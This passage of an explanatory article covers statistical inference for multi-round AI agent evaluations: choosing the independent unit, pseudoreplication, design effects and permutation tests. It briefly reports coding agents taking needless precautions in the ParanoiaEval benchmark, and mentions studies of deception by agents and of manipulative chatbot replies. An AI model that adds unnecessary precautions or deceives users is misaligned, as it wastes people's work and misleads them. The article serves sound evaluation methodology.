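# Statistical inference for multi-round agent evaluations: runs, permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

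## Runs, rounds and the comparison an evaluator wants to make

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it receives an observation, chooses an action (a tool call, a move in a game, a reply to a customer), receives the result and acts again. Researchers test agents with evaluations, which put an agent in a defined situation and apply a scoring rule to what it does. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes single-turn evaluations, which grade one response to one prompt, from multi-turn evaluations, in which the agent works over many steps and changes its surroundings as it goes. Many multi-turn evaluations produce a score at every step. Statistical inference uses those scores to assess whether an agent behaves differently under two conditions, by how much, and how far chance could explain the difference.

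A *round* is one scored step, such as a turn of a conversation or a move in a game. A *run* is one execution of the whole evaluation, with nothing carried over from other runs. Anthropic calls a single attempt at a task a "trial", which is equivalent to a run if nothing carries over between attempts.

Evaluators run an agent several times because the same agent behaves differently on the same task from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems for an agent to fix. The share of problems that an agent solved at the first attempt varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. Runs often diverged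 within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. So if a new agent beats an old one by two points, with one run of each, the difference may be due to chance.

### Agents that share a resource

Shared-resource games illustrate the structure of a multi-round evaluation well because the outcome of each round sets the conditions for the next. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known such game for language models, in which a group of agents harvests from a common stock that grows back. Most models at the time depleted the stock, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a simpler version, with a pool that holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately names the amount it will take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the 100-unit limit. The pool collapses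 once it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version based on electricity. Four copies of one model play neighbours who share an energy reserve and have surplus energy by day and unmet demand at night. The reserve regenerates during the day, when agents can add to it, and they can draw on it at night. Regeneration is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty, so if the group draws heavily for several nights, less regenerates on each following day. In the prompt, each agent is asked to keep its own electricity service going and told that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone, but it is not told to protect the reserve. The agents cannot talk to one another. A run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents do not know this number.

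At the end of each run the researchers compute a "reserve gap". For every round they take the proportion by which the reserve closed below the level at which it grows fastest, count zero if it closed at or above that level, and average over the 24 rounds. The reserve gap is a *run summary*, a single number that summarizes all of a run's rounds. An evaluator can choose other summaries for much the same game. *Theory of Scene* reports how many rounds the pool lasted and how much the agents harvested in total.

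### What a contrast is for

A reserve gap of 0.39 means little without another value to compare it with, so evaluators make runs under at least two conditions. All the runs under one condition form an *arm*, and the difference between two arms in the quantity of interest is a *contrast*. If the arms differ in only one respect, the contrast estimates the effect of that change.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used contrasts to test, among other things, whether agents protect the reserve better when the model reasons longer before acting. They made ten runs at low reasoning effort and ten at high effort for each of three models, all in the same condition of scarcity. For Gemini-3.1-flash-lite the mean gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, far more than run-to-run variation would plausibly produce. For GPT-5.4-mini it worsened from 0.394 to 0.463, and for Grok-4.3 it hardly moved, from 0.576 to 0.581.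 The evaluator wants to know whether GPT-5.4-mini would also do worse at high effort in a fresh set of twenty runs, because the comparison is meant to cover the runs that could have happened as well as the ones that did. The researchers' test provided no good evidence that it would.

Often the change under study is a sentence or two in the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a line added to GovSim that tells each agent how much harvesting would shrink the stock if everyone took that much. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tried a reminder of rules that the agents already had. In their experiment, 16 agents with one job each choose between two servers of limited capacity over four rounds, using a status report that is two rounds out of date. With OpenAI's GPT-6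 Luna and a compact status report, the agents missed 60.9% of deadlines under the basic instructions and 51.6% with a 73-word reminder added. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and a longer report, they missed 19.8% without the reminder and 51.0% with it. Agents in all four of these arms could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. Each figure is an average over 12 groups, and the comparison was not among the study's primary ones, so it is best read as descriptive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a harmless-looking reminder will help.

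### Eight invented runs

The example used here is an invented evaluation, small enough to check every calculation by hand. An agent plays a shared-resource game for 20 rounds per run, and a grader marks each round as over-harvesting or not. The game resembles one in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where each player chooses between restrained and intensive extraction and the remaining stock carries forward. Willis, Zhao and colleagues also chose 20 rounds, partly so that strategies that react to earlier play would have time to become apparent.

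The agent's prompt includes a reminder of the rules in arm A but not in arm B. Each arm has four runs of 20 rounds. The run summary is the over-harvesting rate, the share of rounds in which the agent over-harvested.

| Arm | Over-harvesting rate in each run | Over-harvested rounds | Arm mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reminder) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 24 of 80 | 0.30 |
| B (no reminder) | 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 | 56 of 80 | 0.70 |

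The contrast, B minus A, is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The agent over-harvested in 40 more rounds per hundred without the reminder than with it.

Four runs per arm is a small number, but not an unusual one. Long runs with several agents take time and money, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study built on GovSim, uses five complete runs for each fixed condition. The invented rates also overlap, since the worst run with the reminder (0.60) is worse than the best run without it (0.50). Real data sometimes show no overlap. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared scarcity with a condition in which regeneration could just keep pace with demand, every run under scarcity had a larger reserve gap than every run without it, in all three models. With ten runs on each side, a difference like that is convincing without much statistical analysis.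 The invented contrast is large too, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether one or two unusual runs produced it.

### The basic concepts

Two observations are *independent* if knowing one does not change the odds of the other. Each run starts afresh, so knowing that one run in arm A ended at 0.60 does not change the odds for the next. Rounds within a run share a stock and a history, so knowing that the agent over-harvested in round 7 may well change the odds for round 8.

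The *standard error* of an estimate measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times; it is the standard deviation of the results across those repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for language-model evaluations. For yes-or-no scores with mean $p$ over $n$ independent observations, the standard error of one arm is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the standard error of a difference between two arms is

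$$SE_{B-A}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}.$$

If all the rounds are independent, the invented contrast of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.072 with 80 rounds per arm.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that is meant to capture the true contrast in 95% of repetitions. The share in which it actually does is the interval's *coverage*. Miller's procedure takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.26 to 0.54. If an evaluator underestimates the standard error by treating related rounds as unrelated, the interval is too narrow and its coverage falls below 95%, perhaps far below.

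The *p-value* is the probability of a contrast at least as far from zero as the observed one if the conditions make no difference. For the invented data, it is the probability that eight runs would produce a contrast of 0.40 or more, in either direction, if the reminder had no effect. People often mistake it for the probability that the reminder has no effect, which nobody can compute from these eight runs alone.

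By convention, many researchers report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. The *false positive rate* is how often such a rule reports a difference where none exists. If the reminder had no effect and a hundred teams each repeated the eight-run evaluation, at most about five of them should report one. That holds only if the teams compute their p-values in a way that suits the data. If their method understates how much results vary by chance, more of them will report an effect that doesn't exist.

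Evaluators can also study the role of luck by reusing the runs they have. *Resampling with replacement* means drawing runs from an arm at random and putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs may be drawn more than once and others not at all. Four draws from arm A might give 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.325 instead of the original 0.30. Doing this many times imitates repeating the evaluation and shows how much the contrast might vary.

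*Reassigning labels* means keeping the eight rates fixed and changing which arms they belong to. If the 0.10 run from arm A swaps with one of the 0.80 runs from arm B, the arm means become 0.475 and 0.525, and the contrast shrinks to 0.05. If the reminder had no effect, the labels "A" and "B" would be arbitrary, and contrasts from shuffled labels would be as legitimate as the one the evaluator observed.

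### The same data, counted twice

Suppose an evaluator wants a p-value for the invented contrast and counts rounds. There are 160 of them, 80 in each arm. If the reminder had no effect, both arms would share one underlying rate, and the best guess at it is the overall rate of 80 over-harvested rounds in 160, or 0.50. The evaluator divides the contrast by the standard error that follows from this shared rate:

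$$z=\frac{0.70-0.30}{\sqrt{0.50\times 0.50\times\left(\frac{1}{80}+\frac{1}{80}\right)}}=\frac{0.40}{0.079}=5.06.$$

A contrast 5.06 standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 4 in 10 million. (The standard error is a little larger than the earlier 0.072 because the test assumes a common rate for the two arms. With 0.072 in its place, z would be 5.52 and the p-value smaller still.)

Now suppose the evaluator counts runs, of which there are four in each arm. An exact permutation test compares the observed contrast with the contrasts from every possible reassignment of the eight runs to the two arms. Here it gives a p-value of 0.057.

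The two p-values differ by a factor of more than 100,000, although the agent's behaviour, the arm means and the contrast of 0.40 are the same in both calculations. An evaluator with the smaller p-value would report that reminders curb over-harvesting. The larger p-value is above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so a careful evaluator would want more runs before drawing a firm conclusion. Which p-value is right depends on whether the evaluation produced 160 independent observations or eight.

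Most researchers who have written about this choice are wary of the larger count. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compute one reserve gap per run and test only those, because the state of the reserve links the rounds of a run. Their comparison of low and high reasoning effort in a single model therefore uses 20 observations. Counting every decision by every agent in every round would have given 1,920. *LongDS-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, also does not treat turns from the same task as independent. Miller shows that ignoring dependence can make the standard error far too small even when no agent carries anything forward. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions refer to the same passage, the standard error was 1.34 after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it.

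The p-value of 0.057 does not show that the reminder is useless. The best single estimate of its effect is still 0.40, which would be large if it held up in further runs.

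## Finding the independent unit

An evaluation's *independent unit* is the smallest thing that received its condition separately and shares no history or materials with the others. In the invented evaluation that unit is the run, so there are eight independent observations rather than 160. In other designs it may be a task, a matched pair of runs or a whole group of agents. An evaluator can usually identify the unit before collecting any data.

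### How rounds become related

The most obvious link between rounds is the context window, the text a model reads before each action, which usually includes the earlier rounds. An agent that over-harvested in round 3 reads about it in round 4, and may over-harvest again or hold back to compensate.

The environment also keeps its state between rounds, which links them even if the agent remembers nothing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 copies of a model on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of where the others stood relative to it, then chose to advance, stay or move back. The agents did not see their own earlier actions, but each step started from the positions where the last one ended. The experiment took 122,400 calls to GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers treated only the six starting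 arrangements as independent comparisons.

Agents in the same run also react to one another. If one neighbour draws heavily on a shared reserve, the others may hurry to take their share before it runs out.

All of this can magnify an early accident. Suppose two runs begin in the same way, but in one of them the agent happens to take slightly too much in round 2. The stock is now smaller and the context contains a precedent for heavy harvesting, so the two runs may differ widely by round 20, much like those of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents. Something similar could explain why one run with the reminder ended at 0.60 when the other three ended between 0.10 and 0.30. If so, its 12 over-harvested rounds result from one accident, and an evaluator who treats them as 12 separate observations counts the same accident 12 times.

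### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists ran into the same problem decades ago. Suppose a researcher warms one pond, leaves another alone and weighs 50 fish from each to test whether warming affects weight. She has 50 fish per treatment but only one pond per treatment, so any difference in weight could come from the warming or from anything else that differs between the ponds. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, called this error *pseudoreplication* and defined it as testing for a treatment effect with data from an experiment in which the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not statistically independent.

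Hurlbert found the error in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960. Many of those studies used no inferential statistics, so they could not contain it. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) gives the number that did use them as 101, and the error appeared in 48% of those.

In a later commentary, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, Hurlbert (1993) listed the most common forms of pseudoreplication as simple, temporal and sacrificial. Simple pseudoreplication means taking many measurements from a single unit per treatment, as with the ponds. It is called temporal when the measurements are taken one after another, as when an evaluator makes one long run per arm and counts the rounds. Sacrificial pseudoreplication means having several real units per treatment but pooling their measurements, which discards the evidence of how much the units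 differ. The calculation that gave z = 5.06 for the invented data is sacrificial because it pooled the four runs in each arm and ignored the variation between them, even though the rates in arm A ranged from 0.10 to 0.60.

About twenty years after the original paper, Hurlbert pointed out in a reply to critics that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments. One run per arm is still a poor basis for an agent evaluation if the condition stays the same throughout the run, because the data contain no information about how much two runs of the same arm would differ.

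### Assignment and sampling

Economists often adjust their standard errors for *clustering*, which means allowing for observations that come in groups, such as pupils in schools. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie et al., 2017) argues that the decision should depend on how the study was designed, rather than on the common justification that observations within a group resemble one another. On this view, researchers should adjust if they sampled whole groups or assigned the treatment to whole groups. Otherwise they should leave the standard errors alone, even if an adjustment would change them.

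For the invented evaluation, this gives the same answer as Hurlbert's account. The evaluator writes the reminder into the prompt once and all 20 rounds receive it, so assignment is by run. Sampling is also by run, because the evaluator starts a run and gets whatever 20 rounds follow.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile when the condition changes from round to round. Because the condition is then assigned by round, it seems right to count rounds as the independent units, but the rounds in a run still share a history. Neither account is enough unless the analyst also considers what carries over from one round to the next.

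### Four questions

An evaluator can find the unit by asking:

1. What did I assign to a condition?
2. What state carries over?
3. What do different runs share?
4. To what population should the claim extend?

The independent unit is at least as large as the unit assigned to each condition. If whole runs were assigned to receive the reminder or not, the independent unit is at least a run.

Carried-over state can make the independent unit larger than a single run. If an agent keeps a file of notes from one run to the next, the runs form a chain and count as one unit, however many there are. Resetting all state between runs prevents this. In *ParanoiaEval*, a benchmark of needless precautions by coding agents, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started every run in a fresh software container with its own configuration directory, so that no conversation, cached text or changed file could pass to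 another run.

Runs that pass nothing to one another may still share a task, a random seed, an opponent or a model version. How this affects the comparison between arms depends on which runs share it. If all eight invented runs use the same model version, the comparison is fair, though its result may not hold for the next version. If the provider updates the model after the four runs of arm A and before the four of arm B, nobody can separate the effect of the reminder from that of the update. *Revisiting Hurlbert 1984*, from Reflections on Papers Past, summarizes Hurlbert's advice as interspersing treatments, especially in small experiments. For an agent evaluation, this means alternating the arms in time instead of finishing one before starting the other.

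Evaluators can check whether runs are independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) did this for code-writing models that attempted each problem five times. Pass rates for the first through fifth attempts differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. On problems with both passes and failures, consecutively numbered attempts agreed 49.7% of the time, against 51.9% for attempts further apart, so there was no sign that consecutive attempts were more alike. But all the requests were sent in one batch, so the numbering may not reflect the order in which the models answered. The paper recommends recording the time of each request or interleaving the requests.

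The question of which population a claim covers is the easiest to forget. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied software that tries to predict whether an agent is about to fail, using repeated attempts at the same tasks. For most purposes their unit is one model paired with one task. But when they ask whether prediction is harder for more capable models, they resample the 17 models instead, because the claim is about models in general. Such a claim needs many models, which evaluators seldom have. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% may have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

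In the invented evaluation, the independent unit is the run, and there are eight. The evaluator assigned whole runs to the two arms, and the stock and the context carry over between rounds but not between runs. Both arms use the same game and model, and the claim is about further runs of this agent in this game. To claim that reminders curb over-harvesting in shared-resource games generally, the evaluator would need several games, because the unit would then be the game and these eight runs would supply only one.

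### Common designs

Most multi-round evaluations hold the condition constant for a whole run, so their independent unit is the run. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), for example, studies agents that deal with a simulated customer over several rounds. It grades more than 5,000 rounds but computes its confidence intervals by resampling complete runs.

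#### Several attempts at many tasks

When an agent attempts each of many tasks several times, the independent unit is usually the task, even if every attempt starts afresh. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two software problems ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A hundred more attempts at these two problems would provide very little information about a third. A predictor that assigns every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt itself, will rank a random failure as riskier than a random success 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task, it does no better than chance. In one of their larger data sets, about 70% of the variation in outcomes lay between model-task pairs.

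ParanoiaEval shows how to analyse such data. Its 200 task pairs each contain two versions of a task that differ in one fact, such as whether a certain failure is possible. An agent wastes effort if it takes precautions in the version where the fact makes them unnecessary. Each agent attempted each version three times, for 1,200 runs per agent. Luo and colleagues averaged the three attempts at each version, took the difference within each pair and treated the 200 differences as the independent observations. For Claude Opus 5, the rate of unnecessary precautions was 78.7% without the decisive fact and 58.7% with it, a difference of 20 points (95% interval 13 to 27).

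Even 200 may be too many, because the tasks come from 50 code repositories, four from each, and tasks from the same repository share code and conventions. The task pair is a sensible unit for a claim about new tasks in these repositories. For a claim about other repositories, resampling the 50 repositories would be safer.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) also averages paired differences within each task before computing an interval across tasks. The unit can be a game instead of a task. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. They tested whether one component helped by removing it and measuring the change in score on each of 25 public games. The average score fell by about 20 points. An agent could take up to 2,000 actions in a game, but each game yields one difference,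 so the comparison has 25.

Evaluators who care only about the tasks they have, perhaps because the agent will do those exact jobs, can treat the tasks as fixed and the attempts within each task as the units. Their intervals will often be narrower, but they should not make claims about new tasks.

#### Matched seeds

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. If an evaluator runs both conditions from the same seed, so that both begin with the same stock or the same arrangement of agents, the two runs form a pair. The pair is the independent unit, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair.

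Ezaki and colleagues' circle experiment works this way. They described the agents' positions to the model in three forms, one as summary numbers and two as histograms, and used the same six starting arrangements for each. With the interaction between agents switched off, all three forms produced identical movements from each arrangement, so the matching had worked. In a version with Claude, they ran every arrangement at two strengths of interaction and combined the two results instead of counting them as separate repetitions. For the p-value, they shuffled the labels of the three forms only within each arrangement, because the design compared the forms only within arrangements.

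Two agent runs with the same seed are seldom identical, because the model's outputs still vary. Pairing runs by seed helps to the extent that the starting point affects the outcome.

#### A condition that changes from round to round

Suppose the invented evaluation had shown the reminder in ten randomly chosen rounds of each run and omitted it from the other ten. A permutation test should then repeat that random choice within each run, keeping the outcomes in order and reshuffling which ten rounds are labeled "reminder". Moving labels between runs would be wrong, because the evaluator gave every run exactly ten reminders.

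This test is valid for the hypothesis that the reminder has no effect on any round, however closely the rounds are related. If that hypothesis is true, every round would have turned out the same whichever ten were chosen.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate. A reminder shown in round 6 is still in the context window in round 7, and any stock it saved is still in the pool. The agent therefore still benefits from the reminder in a round that the evaluator labels "no reminder". This could make the difference between the two kinds of round much smaller than the difference between a run with the reminder throughout and a run without it. Abadie and co-authors' argument does not solve this problem, because they assume that treating one unit leaves the outcomes of the others unchanged.

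An evaluator can avoid carry-over by assigning whole runs, which leaves fewer units, or by freezing the state. Ezaki and colleagues froze the state in a follow-up, taking 48 states from their earlier runs and showing each one to GPT 32 times in each of the three forms of description. No answer could affect a later state, so nothing carried over. The form of the description changed the model's choices by nearly four times as much as ordinary variation between repeated measurements. This is strong evidence about single responses, but Ezaki and colleagues note that replaying fixed states cannot test the feedback that builds up over a run. In the shared-resource game, frozen states could establish whether a reminder changes the next harvest, but testing whether it saves the pool would still require complete runs.

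#### Repeats at temperature zero

Repeated runs may also be too similar to count separately. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) asked copies of a model, run at temperature zero, to divide a budget. In one arm, the agents had no private information and never spoke to each other, and three runs produced exactly the same responses. Counting these as three independent runs would give a standard error of zero, but that estimate would be unreliable because the second and third runs only repeated the first.

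Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues report a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers because the way the server grouped requests varied. When the lab used software that removes the effect of grouping, all 1,000 answers were identical. Grouping may also be why Bjarnason and colleagues' runs differed at temperature zero.

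So evaluators should compare the transcripts before counting the runs. If the transcripts are identical, the runs count as one, and the evaluator needs to vary something that will also vary in use, such as the starting state or the task. If the transcripts differ only because of how a server groups requests, the spread between runs may have little to do with how the agent would vary in practice.

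### Agents that talk to each other

When agents interact, the independent unit is the whole run. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of interaction in an experiment called SocCogEval. Each run has eight copies of one model, with the same instructions and settings. Four receive one private briefing about a budget decision, and four receive another. In the interaction arm, the agents then talk in pairs within their own group of four for 30 rounds. In the control arm, the agents receive the same briefings but never talk.

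Before and after, every agent answers a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The researchers add up how far each agent's scores moved on five traits, then average over the eight agents to get one "drift" score per run. For each of two budget scenarios, they made eight runs with interaction and five without, using the model Qwen3-122B.

In the first scenario, about community grants, the mean drift was 1.68 with interaction and 0.76 without it. In the second, about retraining workers, it was 1.63 and 0.71. Both differences are about 0.92, or 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. In the first scenario, every run with interaction had a larger drift than any run without it. The same was true in the second, except for one tie.

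In another arm, the agents wrote private reflections for 30 rounds, with as many calls to the model but no partner, and drifted by 1.45 and 1.43. Roughly three quarters of the effect therefore appeared without social contact, so conversation is not the only possible cause. The remaining difference between talking and reflecting was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also included smaller comparisons on other models, and one of them shows why it matters that both arms use the same model version. For DeepSeek-V3, the runs with and without interaction used different provider labels, and nobody recorded the exact versions, so the two arms may have used different models. Zheng and colleagues disclose this and do not treat the comparison as a verified test of a single version.

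They conclude from the main experiment that interaction breaks the agents' independence. The drift alone doesn't establish that, because conversation could raise every agent's drift by the same amount and leave agents from one run no more alike than agents from different runs. They also make a better argument from the design, which is that agents in a run share a history and affect one another's outcomes. An evaluator also cannot give one agent a conversation without giving its partner the same one, so the evaluator has to assign the condition to the whole group.

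### Can a low correlation justify counting agents?

Dependence between agents in a run can be measured, and if it is close to zero, an evaluator could arguably count each agent as an independent unit. The usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between runs of the same arm. It is normally calculated from round scores, but here it refers to the drift scores of individual agents. A value of 0 means that agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs.

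SocCogEval seems to support the sceptic. Zheng and colleagues' four estimates range from −0.079 to 0.129, where a negative estimate means that the run averages were closer together than expected by chance. The largest estimate implies a *design effect* of 1.91, meaning that clustering makes the variance 1.91 times what it would be if agents were independent. At that level, 40 agents give about as much information as 21 independent ones, a real but not drastic loss.

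With so few runs, however, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% intervals below were calculated for this report from the paper's estimates, using the standard method, which assumes normally distributed scores.

| Scenario and arm | Runs | Estimated correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, interaction | 8 | −0.079 | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Grants, no interaction | 5 | 0.129 | −0.04 to 0.69 |
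| Retraining, interaction | 8 | 0.034 | −0.07 to 0.36 |
| Retraining, no interaction | 5 | 0.043 | −0.08 to 0.57 |

All four intervals include zero, but three also include correlations large enough to greatly reduce the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.69, those 40 agents would provide about as much information as seven independent ones. The highest estimate is probably noise, because it comes from an arm in which the agents never spoke to each other, where one would expect the lowest correlation. Having eight agents per run does little to make the estimates more precise, because the correlation depends on how much runs differ, and there are only five or eight runs to compare.

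The choice of independent unit can change the conclusion. In a side experiment with a simpler form of memory, Zheng and colleagues had three runs in each arm. For the first scenario, treating the 48 agents as independent gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Treating the six runs as independent gives 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs per arm. The researchers rely on the run-level p-value and call the result exploratory.

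An evaluator who counts runs rather than agents will still get a small standard error if the agents are unrelated, because each run's score is an average over eight agents and these averages will lie close together. The evaluator will be less certain of the standard error, which matters most when there are very few runs. In the main experiment, 13 runs were enough for a p-value of 0.0008 in the first scenario.

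The same reasoning applies to rounds. Using runs as the unit also guards against an evaluator choosing the unit after seeing the correlation and picking whichever gives the more impressive result. With hundreds of runs, an evaluator could measure the correlation well enough to show that counting agents or rounds does little harm, but would then have enough runs to count runs instead.

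## How much counting rounds overstates the evidence, and whether to buy runs or rounds

Counting rounds instead of runs makes a result look stronger than it is. An evaluator can estimate by how much from the number of rounds in a run and how alike those rounds are. The same calculation helps the evaluator decide whether to spend a budget on longer runs or on more runs.

### The design effect

Suppose the round scores in one arm have variance $\sigma^2$, any two rounds of the same run have correlation $\rho$, and rounds from different runs are uncorrelated. This $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, equals the share of variance between runs, because whatever the rounds of one run have in common also distinguishes that run from the others.

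The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A run of $m$ rounds has $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so the run's average score has variance

$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If the rounds were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of rounds by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent rounds that would estimate the mean equally well.

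To find $\rho$ for the invented data, the evaluator needs the variance within runs and the variance between them. In a run with over-harvesting rate $p$, the yes-or-no scores have variance $p(1-p)$, which the evaluator multiplies by 20/19 because the rate comes from the same 20 rounds. The average over the eight runs is 0.195. The run rates themselves have a variance of 0.0467 in arm A and 0.0200 in arm B, or 0.0333 on average. Part of that is only the luck of having 20 rounds, which contributes 0.195/20 = 0.0097. The remaining 0.0236 is the between-run variance, so

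$$\rho=\frac{0.0236}{0.0236+0.195}\approx 0.11,\qquad 1+19\rho\approx 3.05.$$

The 80 rounds in each arm are therefore worth about 26 independent ones.

If the evaluator counts rounds, a correlation of only 0.11 makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3.05, or 1.75. The usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors is then only 1.12 true standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a contrast beyond that threshold about 26% of the time, compared with the test's nominal false positive rate of 5%.

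Counting rounds overstates the evidence more when runs are longer. The table varies only the run length, with four runs per arm and a correlation of 0.11.

| Rounds per run | Rounds per arm | Design effect | Effective rounds per arm | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 14 | 10% |
| 20 | 80 | 3.1 | 26 | 26% |
| 40 | 160 | 5.2 | 31 | 39% |
| 100 | 400 | 11.7 | 34 | 57% |

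Four runs, however long, can never provide more evidence than about 37 independent rounds, which is 4 divided by the correlation.

Eight runs give a very poor estimate of the correlation, as in SocCogEval, so dividing the sample size by three is not a reliable way to correct the round-level test. The same standard method, which is only approximate for yes-or-no data, gives a 95% interval for $\rho$ from about 0.02 to 0.44. The design effect could be anything from 1.3 to 9.4.

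### Lasting differences and fading correlation

The derivation assumed that rounds 1 and 20 are as closely related as rounds 1 and 2. That is reasonable if runs differ in some lasting way, for example if an agent decides in round 1 never to take more than ten units and keeps to that until the end. But an agent might also over-harvest in streaks, where each round resembles the one before but the resemblance fades quickly as rounds get further apart. Statisticians call this *serial correlation*.

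*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) studies such streaks in conversations with language models. It classifies each turn by whether a given behaviour is present or absent, and estimates the probability of moving from each state to the other. The researchers found that a behaviour tends to persist once it has appeared. In the invented game, an agent might over-harvest with probability 0.65 after a round in which it over-harvested and 0.15 after a round in which it did not. Its long-run rate would be 0.30, as in arm A. The correlation between neighbouring rounds, $r$, is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.50.

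In this model the correlation falls to $r^2$ for rounds two steps apart, $r^3$ for three, and so on. The same pattern holds in a *first-order autoregressive series*, in which each score keeps a fraction $r$ of the previous score's deviation from the mean and adds fresh noise. Summing the covariances for a long series of $n$ rounds gives an effective sample size for the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

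With $r$ = 0.50, 80 rounds are worth about 27. For runs as short as 20 rounds, the formula is slightly too severe, because it includes correlations between rounds further apart than the length of a run. The documentation for polyzymd, a package for analysing simulations, gives a version that allows for the length of the series, $m$. It multiplies the variance by $1+2\sum_t r^t(1-t/m)$, which is 2.8 instead of 3 in this example, and 11 instead of 19 with $r$ = 0.90.

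So with 80 rounds per arm, a lasting intraclass correlation of 0.11 and a fading correlation of about 0.5 between neighbouring rounds reduce the effective number of rounds by almost the same amount. Doubling the length of the runs raises that number only from 26 to 31 if the correlation lasts, but nearly doubles it if the correlation fades, because the second half of each run is then almost uncorrelated with the first.

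The eight run rates can't distinguish the two, since they don't include the order of the rounds. An evaluator with the full record can check whether runs with a high rate in the first ten rounds also have a high rate in the last ten, compared with other runs in the same arm. If they do, the differences last, though eight runs would give only a rough answer.

### One number per run

Analysing run summaries makes this diagnosis unnecessary for the test itself. The four rates in arm A differ for every reason that makes runs differ, including lasting habits, streaks and the luck of 20 rounds. Their variance of 0.0467 already contains all of these in the right proportions, and so does the 0.0200 in arm B. The standard error of the contrast is

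$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0467}{4}+\frac{0.0200}{4}}=0.129,$$

against 0.072 when the evaluator counts rounds. No correlation appears in the calculation. The method requires only that the runs be independent of one another.

Regression models can also use the individual rounds, but they need correct assumptions about how the rounds are related. A model with a separate intercept for each run accounts for lasting differences between runs, but it misses streaks unless the analyst adds a term for them. A correction based on $r$ does account for streaks. However, if the analyst calculates $r$ separately within each run, the correction misses lasting differences between runs because each calculation subtracts that run's own average.

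When each run is summarized by one number, four runs per arm give an uncertain estimate of the variance, so p-values based on the normal distribution are unreliable. The evaluator must also decide how to weight runs of unequal length. If a pool collapses in round 6 of one run and survives for 20 rounds in another, averaging the two rates gives both runs the same weight, whereas pooling their rounds gives the longer run more than three times as much. Equal weights suit a question about what happens in a typical run, but a summary that records the collapse itself, such as the number of rounds survived, may suit it better.

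### Schessl's study of conversations

The invented data show how large the error could be. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tried to measure it in real data, using 202 conversations between a handful of German-speaking users and four chatbots. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs (a message and its reply). Schessl calculated 66 metrics for the turn pairs, such as how far the meaning of the text had moved since the previous turn, and tested whether they were associated with any of three labels, one of which marked manipulative replies. A language model assigned the labels, and a linguist reviewed a sample of them.

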